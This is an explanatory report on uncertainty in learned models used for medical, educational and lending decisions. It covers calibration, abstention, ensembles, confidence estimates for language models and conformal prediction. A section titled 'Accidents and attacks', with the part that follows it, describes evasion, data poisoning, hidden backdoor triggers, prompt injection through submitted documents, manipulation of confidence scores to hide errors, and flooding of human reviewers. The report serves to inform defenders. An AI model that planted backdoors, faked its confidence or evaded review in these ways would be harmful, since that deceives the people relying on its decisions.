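# Uncertainty and Security Risks in Learned Models Used for Decisions in Medicine, Education and Finance

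## Where a learned model's uncertainty comes from and how it becomes a security problem

A learned model is a computer program that takes its behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers collect records of past patients, exam scripts or borrowers, with the result in each case, and run a training procedure that searches for a formula to reproduce those results. The formula then predicts the result for each new case. Hospitals use such models to help decide whom to treat, schools to help grade students, and banks to help decide who gets a loan. The data never fully determine the formula, so its predictions are uncertain. Statisticians have long studied this uncertainty, but it becomes a security problem when someone has a reason to exploit what the data left undetermined, or to tamper with the figure that a doctor or loan officer uses to judge how far to trust a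 prediction.

### One loan application, from data to decision

Suppose a 26-year-old woman applies for a mortgage. She has a steady salary, one credit card and a two-year-old credit file. The lender trained its model on mortgages from earlier years, each with a description of the borrower and labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The model uses her details to estimate the probability that she will repay, and she gets the loan if that probability is above a cut-off.

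Some of the uncertainty comes from the outcomes themselves. Gray (2024) points out in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* that some people with similar demographic and financial characteristics default and others do not. Two borrowers can have the same income, debts and payment history, and then one loses her job. The best a model can do is give both the same probability of default.

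Her short file is a different problem, because it gives the model little information. This problem is common. In December 2020, 7.0 million American adults (2.7%) had no credit record, and another 9.8% had a record too old or too sparse to score, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) paper *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025). The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts the unscored group at 25 million people.

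Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, matched the credit files of a large panel of Americans with property and demographic records. They found that a widely used credit score predicted later default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Training a separate model for each group and giving the disadvantaged groups more weight hardly changed the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or few years of history, explained roughly half of it. A better algorithm would therefore probably not help these applicants much, and lenders would need more information about them.

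Some of the labels are wrong. If a creditor never reports a default, the loan enters the training data as a good one. Blattner and Nelson name uneven default reporting as one likely cause of the gap that remained. Applicants whom the lender refused have no label, since nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Even official statistics have gaps of this sort. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 11.0% of adults had no credit record in 2010. Ten years later, Kambara and Luce cut the figure to 5.8%, mainly because the original data had inadvertently left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

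The lender's engineers then choose a type of model, a way to fill in missing values, a set of loans to hold back for testing, and random starting values for the training run. Gray calls the range of models that the same data could have produced a "multiverse", in which no model is necessarily more correct than another. When equally accurate models decide the same case differently, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. For example, two versions that differ only in their random starting values might give the applicant a 0.86 and a 0.79 chance of repaying. With a cut-off of 0.82, those starting values would determine whether she gets the loan.

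Finally, the world may have changed since the lender collected its data, a problem called distribution shift. A model trained on loans from years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a well-known example from public health. Google's model for predicting flu outbreaks from search queries worked well at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and it ended in 2015. Users had changed how they searched, partly because Google had changed its own product.

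The way a lender handles uncertainty can also disadvantage people from groups it has less data on. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated repayment probability of 0.90. The plausible range is 0.88 to 0.92 for the first, who comes from a well-documented group, and 0.78 to 0.97 for the second. A cautious lender that requires the lower end of the range to be at least 0.85 approves the first and refuses the second, only because it has less data on people like her. Gray, following Goodman and Flaxman, calls this uncertainty bias and notes that it can arise even when the data themselves are unbiased.

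### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers divide these sources into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one has, because the same input can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can remove the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

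They also divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts by comparing three predictors: the best one possible given what the lender records about each applicant, the best one within the engineers' chosen type of model, and the one that training actually produced. Model uncertainty is the difference between the first and the second. Approximation uncertainty is the difference between the second and the third, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the best possible predictor.

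A single probability does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The chance of heads is one half for a coin that everyone knows to be fair, and also one half for a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. A standard formula tries to separate the two kinds by measuring total uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and splitting it into two parts. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain on average for somebody who knew the true process, and the epistemic part is the information that knowing the process would add about the outcome. For the fair coin, the whole bit is aleatoric. For the coin of unknown bias, about 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic. The difference matters in practice because it might be worth waiting for more information about the applicant, whereas waiting would not make a fair coin more predictable.

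The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that recording one more feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. If the lender knows only incomes, good and bad borrowers overlap. Once it also records savings, they may separate, although the model then needs more data to learn where. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a model whose training data all come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The model has to predict in a second region, where it has no data and a hidden switch fixes the label. One observation from the second region would reveal the switch completely, but no amount of data from the first would. The standard formula classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic. The common textbook definition does not, because it requires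 epistemic uncertainty to vanish with more training data. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition.

Young's argument can be extended to lending, where refused applicants come close to this construction. A bank that refuses everyone with a short credit file would learn very little about them from another million loans to people with long files. It would have to lend to some of the people it refuses. Young also analyses a noisy version of the model in which a few observations come from the neglected region. In that version, if one loan in 100,000 goes to applicants with short files, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after the first 50,000 loans. One could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young replies that this abandons the textbook definition, and that the tools in use assume more data of the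 same kind. The wording "more or better data" still classes uncertainty about refused applicants as epistemic, which seems sensible.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has ruled out every possibility except that an outcome is certain to happen or certain not to. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but almost at its minimum if it means how many remain. They also cite experiments in which separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This does not make the concepts identical, since the estimators may be flawed, but a vendor's two uncertainty scores may provide nearly the same information.

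### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A loan officer or a doctor usually sees only one number, the model's confidence. Confidence is the probability, reported by the model or computed from its outputs, that its answer is right. If the model puts the chance of repayment at 0.30, its answer is "default" and its confidence is 0.70. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

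The customary summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. Take 1,000 loan predictions. In 600 of them the confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy 0.90; in the other 400 the confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy 0.72. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. The model is slightly overconfident in the upper group and slightly underconfident in the lower one, and the absolute value stops the two from cancelling.

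Gaps between confidence and accuracy can still cancel within a group. The 600 confident predictions include 60 errors. Suppose 60 of those 600 applicants have short files, and the model is right about only half of them despite a stated confidence of 0.95. They account for 30 errors, and accuracy for the remaining 540 applicants is about 94%. The ECE is still 0.038, so it does not reveal the model's overconfidence about people with short files. A low ECE does not imply a useful model either. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* observes that if 60% of cases belong to one class, a model that gives every case a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated but has poor accuracy.

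According to the same 2025 review, gaps calculated from bins with few predictions have very high variance. This affects any small group, because its bins contain few predictions.

A model's confidence matters most when it triggers an action, such as abstention. A model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, and the case then usually passes to a person. Guo and colleagues describe a medical use, in which doctors take over when a diagnostic network has low confidence. In the loan example, a model with a threshold of 0.80 decides 600 of 1,000 applications and passes the other 400 to loan officers. Abstention lowers the model's error rate from 17% (172 errors in 1,000 decisions) to 10% (60 in 600), and the officers have a chance to catch the other 112 errors.

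Abstaining when confidence is low works only if the model is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, explain why it may not be. Models tend to be least confident near the boundary between "approve" and "refuse", which is reasonable where training data are plentiful. Where there are no training data, the type of model determines where the boundary falls, and distance from it is little evidence that an answer is correct. An applicant with a rare combination of features can therefore receive a confident answer that no data support. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine such cases. Recalibrating the confidence figures is no substitute, because abstention depends on how confidence ranks the cases, and Rabanser's University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), shows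 that calibration alone cannot correct ranking errors.

### Accidents and attacks

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected loss from outcomes whose probabilities are known, while uncertainty covers outcomes whose probabilities are unknown or only partly known. An outcome counts as a harm only if the loss exceeds some threshold of severity. Ordinary training minimises average error on past data, which addresses risk but not uncertainty.

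A model's average error rate becomes a worse guide to harm when somebody wants the model to fail. Without an attacker, errors fall on whichever cases happen to arrive, so a measured error rate of 1% means about ten errors in 1,000 applications. An attacker looks for the cases where the model is wrong. A fraud ring that discovers one profile the model wrongly approves can submit it under a hundred names. The error rate on those applications is 100%, so the average does not limit the harm. CSET concludes that machine learning performs worst where people have an incentive to subvert it, as in fraud detection.

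A source's record of reliability can make an attack on it more damaging. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced explosions at the White House. The account was a useful target because the agency had rarely been wrong. The Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. CSET partly blames trading programs that rated the tweet as reliable, though it says the full story is unknown.

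*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) distinguishes two error rates. Nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. Abstaining on every input would not be a workable defense for a lender, because it would reduce adversarial error to zero but raise nominal error to 100%.

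Four types of attack recur in the literature, and they differ in the access they require:

- An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so as to alter the model's output, and anyone who supplies inputs can attempt it, such as an applicant or a mortgage broker.
- Poisoning is tampering with training or calibration data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is open to data suppliers, to insiders and to outsiders whose records end up in the data.
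- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger, and whoever trains or supplies the model can plant one, as can a successful poisoner.
- Prompt injection places text in material that a language model is to process, which the model then follows as an instruction, and anyone who can submit a document, such as a payslip or an essay, can try it.

The changes in an evasion attack can be very small. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a model correctly classed as negative until someone replaced "this" with "that". *Playing it Safe* (2019) gives the example of stickers that make an object detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and proposes abstention as a defence. A medical model that may be under attack could give no diagnosis and recommend further tests.

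### Three routes from uncertainty to security risk

When the data don't determine how a model behaves on some inputs, someone can choose that behaviour. For example, two models might agree on all 10,000 of a lender's test cases and differ only on applicants with one unusual pairing of employer and postcode, which occurs nowhere in the data. No accuracy test on those cases can distinguish the models. An honest engineer would end up with one of them by chance, but a dishonest engineer could pick the one that approves a friend. An attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately creates such a difference and keeps its trigger secret. Epistemic uncertainty therefore helps an insider hide the choice, because the favoured decision looks like another arbitrary result of training.

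An attacker can raise or lower a model's reported confidence, whether or not the answer changes. Raising it lets a wrong decision through without review, while lowering it sets a sound application aside as uncertain or gives an institution a pretext to reject it. Rabanser shows that such manipulation can hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high, so someone who monitors only accuracy would miss it. The attacker can also be the institution that runs the model, such as a lender that falsifies its own model's uncertainty.

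An attacker can also overload the people who review uncertain cases. The officers in the example receive 400 of every 1,000 applications. An attacker who submits 400 more on which the model is uncertain doubles the officers' work without causing the model to make an error. The lender can let the queue grow, hurry the reviews, or lower the threshold, but a lower threshold lets through some of the 112 errors that abstention would have caught. If no person reviews the uncertain cases, uncertainty leads directly to refusal. *When Not to Classify* (2017) describes a well-designed biometric system as one that denies access if there is significant doubt about a person's identity. This keeps impostors out, but it also allows anyone who can create that doubt to lock out the rightful user.

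### What different kinds of evidence can show

How serious these routes are is mostly an empirical question, though mathematical proof can settle part of it. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried yet, but it guarantees nothing where those assumptions fail. The guarantee may also be weaker than it sounds. For example, conformal prediction produces sets of possible answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate, but it usually guarantees that rate only on average over all cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case.

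In laboratory experiments, researchers can retrain a model many times and count the people whose decision changes, which measures how much the data did not determine. They can also stage attacks, but a successful one shows only that the attack is possible for someone with the access they assumed, not how many people have that access or would use it. Field studies measure errors in real clinics, schools and banks, but only for one place and period, and their figures omit attacks that went unnoticed. Trials that randomly assign people to see or not to see a model's confidence can establish whether seeing it improves their decisions. Audits examine what a particular institution did with its model, as far as the law or the institution allows.

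## How uncertainty is estimated and how the methods compare in tests

Engineers can estimate a learned model's uncertainty from its output probabilities, from disagreement between several models, or from the distance between a case and the training data. With a language model, they can also sample several answers to the same question or prompt it for a confidence figure. These methods differ in the computation and access they require. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most worked well on questions with one right answer but much worse on other questions.

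### Probabilities from a single model

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the raw score for answer k. The highest of these probabilities is the simplest estimate of confidence, and it costs nothing extra. It ignores how the remaining probability divides among the other answers. Suppose a diagnostic model gives one patient probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and almost zero for three diseases, and another patient 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Confidence is 0.70 for both, but the doctor has two diseases to consider for the first patient and three for the second. Entropy reflects the difference:

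H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The entropy is 0.88 bits for the first patient and 1.18 for the second. When there are only two answers, such as "will repay" and "will default", entropy and the highest probability rank cases in the same order, so it makes no difference which a lender uses for abstention.

Neither figure corrects an overconfident model. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling for that purpose in 2017. It divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

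p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose the temperature T on labelled cases kept out of training, usually by minimising the average of −log p(correct answer). A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. In a two-answer loan model, T = 1.5 reduces a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88 and one of 0.70 to 0.64.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's answers, because the largest score is still the largest after all the scores are divided by the same temperature. With two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, so the 600 of 1,000 applications the model is most confident about are the same as before. A single temperature can't correct an error that affects only one group. If the model is badly overconfident about applicants with short credit files, a temperature high enough to fix that would make it underconfident about everyone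 else.

### Ensembles, dropout sampling and distance from the training data

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. Engineers average the models' predictions and treat disagreement between them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Training many models takes a lot of computation, but some substitutes need less. Dropout sampling uses one neural network and randomly switches off some of its units for each prediction, so repeated runs give slightly different answers. Rabanser instead combines predictions from versions of the model saved at intermediate points of a single training run.

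The formula that divides total uncertainty into two parts applies directly to an ensemble. With M members, where member m predicts p_m and the average prediction is p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + mutual information

The first term on the right, the expected entropy, estimates the aleatoric part, and the mutual information estimates the epistemic part. The mutual information is zero if all members make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions diverge. In the example below, three models estimate the chance that two applicants will repay.

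| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.001 |
| Applicant B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.720 | 0.161 |

A loan officer who saw only the average would treat the two applicants alike. For applicant A, the models all estimate that about three in ten such borrowers default, and more records of the same kind would probably not change that estimate. For applicant B, the estimate depends heavily on which model the lender trained, so more information about her, or about borrowers like her, might resolve the uncertainty.

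Agreement between the members of an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. For example, three models might all wrongly apply a pattern learned from long credit files to an applicant with a short one.

Distance from the training data is a more direct check for unfamiliar cases. One version takes the average distance from an input to its ten nearest training cases. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an input x with the centre μ of the training data:

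d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary, both individually and together. If income were the only feature, with a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, an applicant earning $120,000 would be at a distance of 3 from the mean. For images and text, engineers usually measure distance between the network's internal representations, because two pictures of the same disease can differ in almost every pixel.

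A distance score could flag an applicant with a rare combination of features, even if the model's output probability is high. However, a larger distance does not always mean a larger chance of error. An applicant with a very high income is unusual, but the lending decision may be easy. A typical applicant may still have an even chance of defaulting, and distance does not measure this aleatoric uncertainty.

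### Confidence in a language model's answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer, so long answers score badly. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66 and eight give 0.43, even if the longer answer only adds a polite opening. Many methods instead average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives both answers the same score. Even then, a low score may reflect a choice between several wordings rather than doubt about the facts.

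Repeated sampling estimates confidence without using token probabilities. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and takes the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in that answer. If eight of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. This works with any model that returns text, but ten samples require roughly ten times as much computation as one. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times would receive a confidence of 1.

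Free-text answers can have the same meaning but different wording. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning, often using a second language model, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model is asked ten times which hormone type 1 diabetics lack, and it answers "insulin" four times, "it is insulin" three times, "the hormone insulin" twice and "cortisol" once. The entropy is 1.85 bits if each wording is counted separately, but 0.47 bits if the nine insulin answers are grouped together. This example uses only counts, while the usual version also weights the answers by their token probabilities.

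The user can also ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer is right, which researchers call verbalised or stated confidence. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it need not match any probability inside the model. Other methods train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right.

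The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy | Output probabilities |
| Temperature scaling | Output probabilities and labelled cases |
| Ensemble | Several trained models |
| Dropout sampling | Control over the network while it runs |
| Distance from training data | Training data, and usually internal representations |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for each token, which some providers withhold |
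| Repeated sampling | Text answers only |
| Semantic entropy | Text answers, plus token probabilities in the usual version |
| Stated confidence | Text answers only |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers |

A school or clinic that rents a language model from a provider may be limited to the methods that work with text answers. Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into prediction sets, but the choice of score affects how informative the sets are.

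### How tests measure an uncertainty estimate

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives 80 answers a confidence of 0.95, of which 76 are right, and 20 answers a confidence of 0.20, of which 4 are right. Both have an ECE of zero. But model A's confidence does not help a reviewer decide which answers to check, while checking model B's 20 least confident answers would find 16 of its 20 errors.

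The Brier score does distinguish them. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Model A scores 0.16 and model B scores 0.07. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right from wrong answers, so on its own it doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

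For abstention, the most useful measure is the error rate among a model's most confident answers, plotted against the share of cases answered. If model B answers only the 80% of cases it is most confident about, its error rate falls from 20% to 5%. Model A would have to choose its 80% at random, so its error rate would stay at about 20%. A perfect ranking by confidence would remove the 20 wrong answers and bring the error rate to zero.

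The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) reduces such a curve to one number. In the version that Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use, it compares areas under curves of answer quality against the share of answers rejected:

PRR = (AUC_method − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

A ratio of 0 means the method does no better than rejecting answers at random, and a ratio of 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve at 75% of answers rejected, since a system that rejects nearly everything has little use. The ratio depends only on ranking, so halving every confidence figure a model produces would not change the ratio but might make calibration very poor.

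### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school entrance test. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. On the logic problems, accuracy was only 58.6% and the models were overconfident, though only 86 of these questions remained after data cleaning. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for the models, all but the smallest were underconfident.

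When different subjects are compared, the gap could come from difficulty or from something else about the questions. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote a test in which only difficulty changes. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, estimated the person's age at death, and gave a probability that the estimate was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

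Confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by less than accuracy did, a pattern psychologists have long found in people too. The nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends partly on the questions in the test, and an easier set could have shown underconfidence. A hospital that checks a model on routine cases could get a reassuring result even if the model is overconfident about difficult ones.

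In the lifespan test, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models also gave multiples of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. These results may not apply to diagnoses or loan decisions, because all 11 models date from 2024 and 2025 and life expectancy is an unusually orderly subject. For three of the models, Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities. The two had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence was often slightly better. The comparison was not entirely fair, because a model that has already written "the answer is C"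 in its reasoning will give the token "C" a very high probability.

### Questions with several right answers

A question like "name an animal that lives in the desert" has many right answers, and a model that has learned all of them should spread its probability over them. Most uncertainty methods treat this spread as ignorance. If there are N equally good answers, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty score of log N based on token probabilities, so the model appears more uncertain as it learns more good answers.

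Goloburda and colleagues measured how much this matters. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them. They then tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For the vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. Some of the average prediction-rejection ratios were:

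| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

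Semantic density, which scores an answer by how close its meaning is to that of other probable answers, did best on questions with one right answer and lost much of its lead on other questions. The score for stated confidence fell the most when several answers were right. The averages for stated confidence also combine very different scores for different models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for the smallest Llama model.

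Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and kept to it across repeated answers, so uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. This is arguably the more dangerous failure in a clinic. If a doctor's question omits the patient's age, ten identical answers may only mean that the model assumed the same age each time.

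Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical explanation of the trouble with several right answers. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric part. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p* and is zero only if the two are identical. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic part.

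When only one answer is right, the epistemic part reduces to −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability thinly cannot have assigned much to the right answer. Low entropy does not guarantee a small error, since the model may be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average error cannot be confidently wrong very often. Entropy is therefore a reasonable guide to lack of knowledge in this case.

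The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. One test question used by Tomov and colleagues asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle", and the estimated true distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matches this distribution exactly has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the same as a model that splits its probability evenly among three wrong answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the model's distribution alone can separate the two cases, because any given distribution could exactly match one true distribution and be badly wrong for another.

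Ensembles have the same weakness. The three models in the loan example disagreed about applicant B, with a mutual information of 0.161 bits. At least two of them must be wrong about her, but their average prediction would still be exactly right if her true chance of repaying were 0.70.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers for 468 questions in one ambiguous dataset and 2,553 in another by counting how often each answer appears with the question's key terms in English Wikipedia. They scored each method by how often it correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, whose trivia questions have single answers, scores across six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. On the two ambiguous datasets, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 and from 0.56 to 0.67. An ensemble of three different language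 models fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on the smaller ambiguous dataset. Many methods ranked the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order.

These results look worse than those of Goloburda and colleagues, whose methods all still beat random rejection, on average, when several answers were right. This is probably because the two studies define error differently. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer. Under Tomov and colleagues' definition, a model that always names metformin for type 2 diabetes has a large error, because other drugs are also valid and the model gives them no probability. That error matters to a doctor who wants to know how the options compare, but may not matter to one who just needs a suitable drug. Wikipedia counts are also a debatable standard of truth, although two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

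For most decisions in medicine or lending, the looser definition seems closer to what people need, so "near-random" probably overstates the practical problem, though the loss is still considerable. Institutions might avoid part of it by asking narrower questions. Asking whether metformin is suitable for a particular patient allows fewer acceptable answers than asking which drug to prescribe, so disagreement between sampled answers would be more informative.

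### New data, thresholds and prompts

Experiments with image classifiers around 2019 showed that calibration on familiar data does not guarantee calibration under distribution shift. Temperature scaling made models well calibrated on ordinary test pictures, but they became overconfident again when researchers blurred the pictures or added noise. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, though they also got worse as the shift grew. Later work on language models has examined whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions still works on another.

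Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether uncertainty thresholds set on one group of questions work on another. They tested 19 methods using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They set each threshold on 500 questions to catch a target share of the model's wrong answers, then measured the share it caught among 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They averaged the gap between the target and actual shares over all targets from 0% to 100%. When the 500 questions also came from TriviaQA, most average gaps were around 0.05 or less on Llama-3-8B. When they came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, some became very large.

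One such method asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of "true". Its gap on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.035 to 0.255. With that gap, a clinic that aimed to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%. Stated confidence already had a large gap on familiar questions, 0.172, which rose to 0.280 with the mathematics problems. The gap for semantic entropy rose from 0.035 to 0.073, and it was one of the few methods to stay below 0.10 in every combination. This is a severe test because trivia and school mathematics are very different. Even so, several methods did slightly better on GPT-4o-mini with thresholds from other data. A hospital moving a model from one ward to another would probably face a smaller shift, but keeping the old threshold without checking it on local cases would still be unwise.

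Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding one or two typing errors, or three earlier questions and answers as in a continuing chat, had little effect on most methods. Instructing the model to be confident and avoid hesitation reduced performance more. On GPT-4o-mini, this instruction particularly affected methods based on token probabilities, while methods that compare sampled answers were less affected. Such an instruction could come from a product team that wants a more assured tone, as well as from an attacker.

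In the same tests, methods designed for short answers could be adapted to long answers containing many claims, but they worked less well there. Combining the scores of several methods noticeably improved performance, and even a plain average was effective.

The models in these tests are now fairly old. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna, on three datasets: graduate-level questions, very hard expert questions, and a task of inferring personal attributes from synthetic Reddit posts. Their baseline was simple repeated sampling with ten samples per question. They compared it with stated confidence, averaged over several runs, and with a method that rephrases the question before each sample.

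Neither stated confidence nor rephrasing improved much on the baseline, repeated sampling. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and calibration measure, stated confidence was never significantly better than the baseline, and its ECE was 8.6% higher on average. Rephrasing was significantly better in three combinations and significantly worse in three others. It lowered the average ECE by 3.1% but raised the average Brier score by 2.0%.

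This is consistent with the good calibration that Michael and colleagues found for reasoning models in the lifespan test. They did not compare stated confidence with repeated sampling, and the questions that Biéchy and colleagues used were mostly much harder. An institution that can see only a model's text answers should therefore ask a vendor to show that any confidence score more elaborate than repeated sampling performs better on the institution's own cases.

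## What can be proved about coverage, robustness and backdoors

Conformal prediction reaches its chosen coverage even if the underlying confidence score is poor, although the prediction sets are then larger. Researchers have proved this and extended the result to some kinds of attack. They have also proved that some other goals, such as detecting every backdoor, cannot be achieved. Institutions often cannot check whether these proofs' assumptions about the attacker hold.

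### Why conformal prediction reaches its target

The usual version, split conformal prediction, requires some labelled cases that played no part in training. Suppose a hospital has a model that chooses among several diseases, and has kept back n = 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows. It wants sets that contain the true disease 90% of the time, so it accepts an error rate of a = 0.1. It then takes three steps:

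1. Give each of the 99 patients a score, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that patient's true disease. A high score means the model thought the true disease unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th score.
3. For a new patient, score every possible disease in the same way and put those at or below the threshold in the set.

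If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets a set of two diseases.

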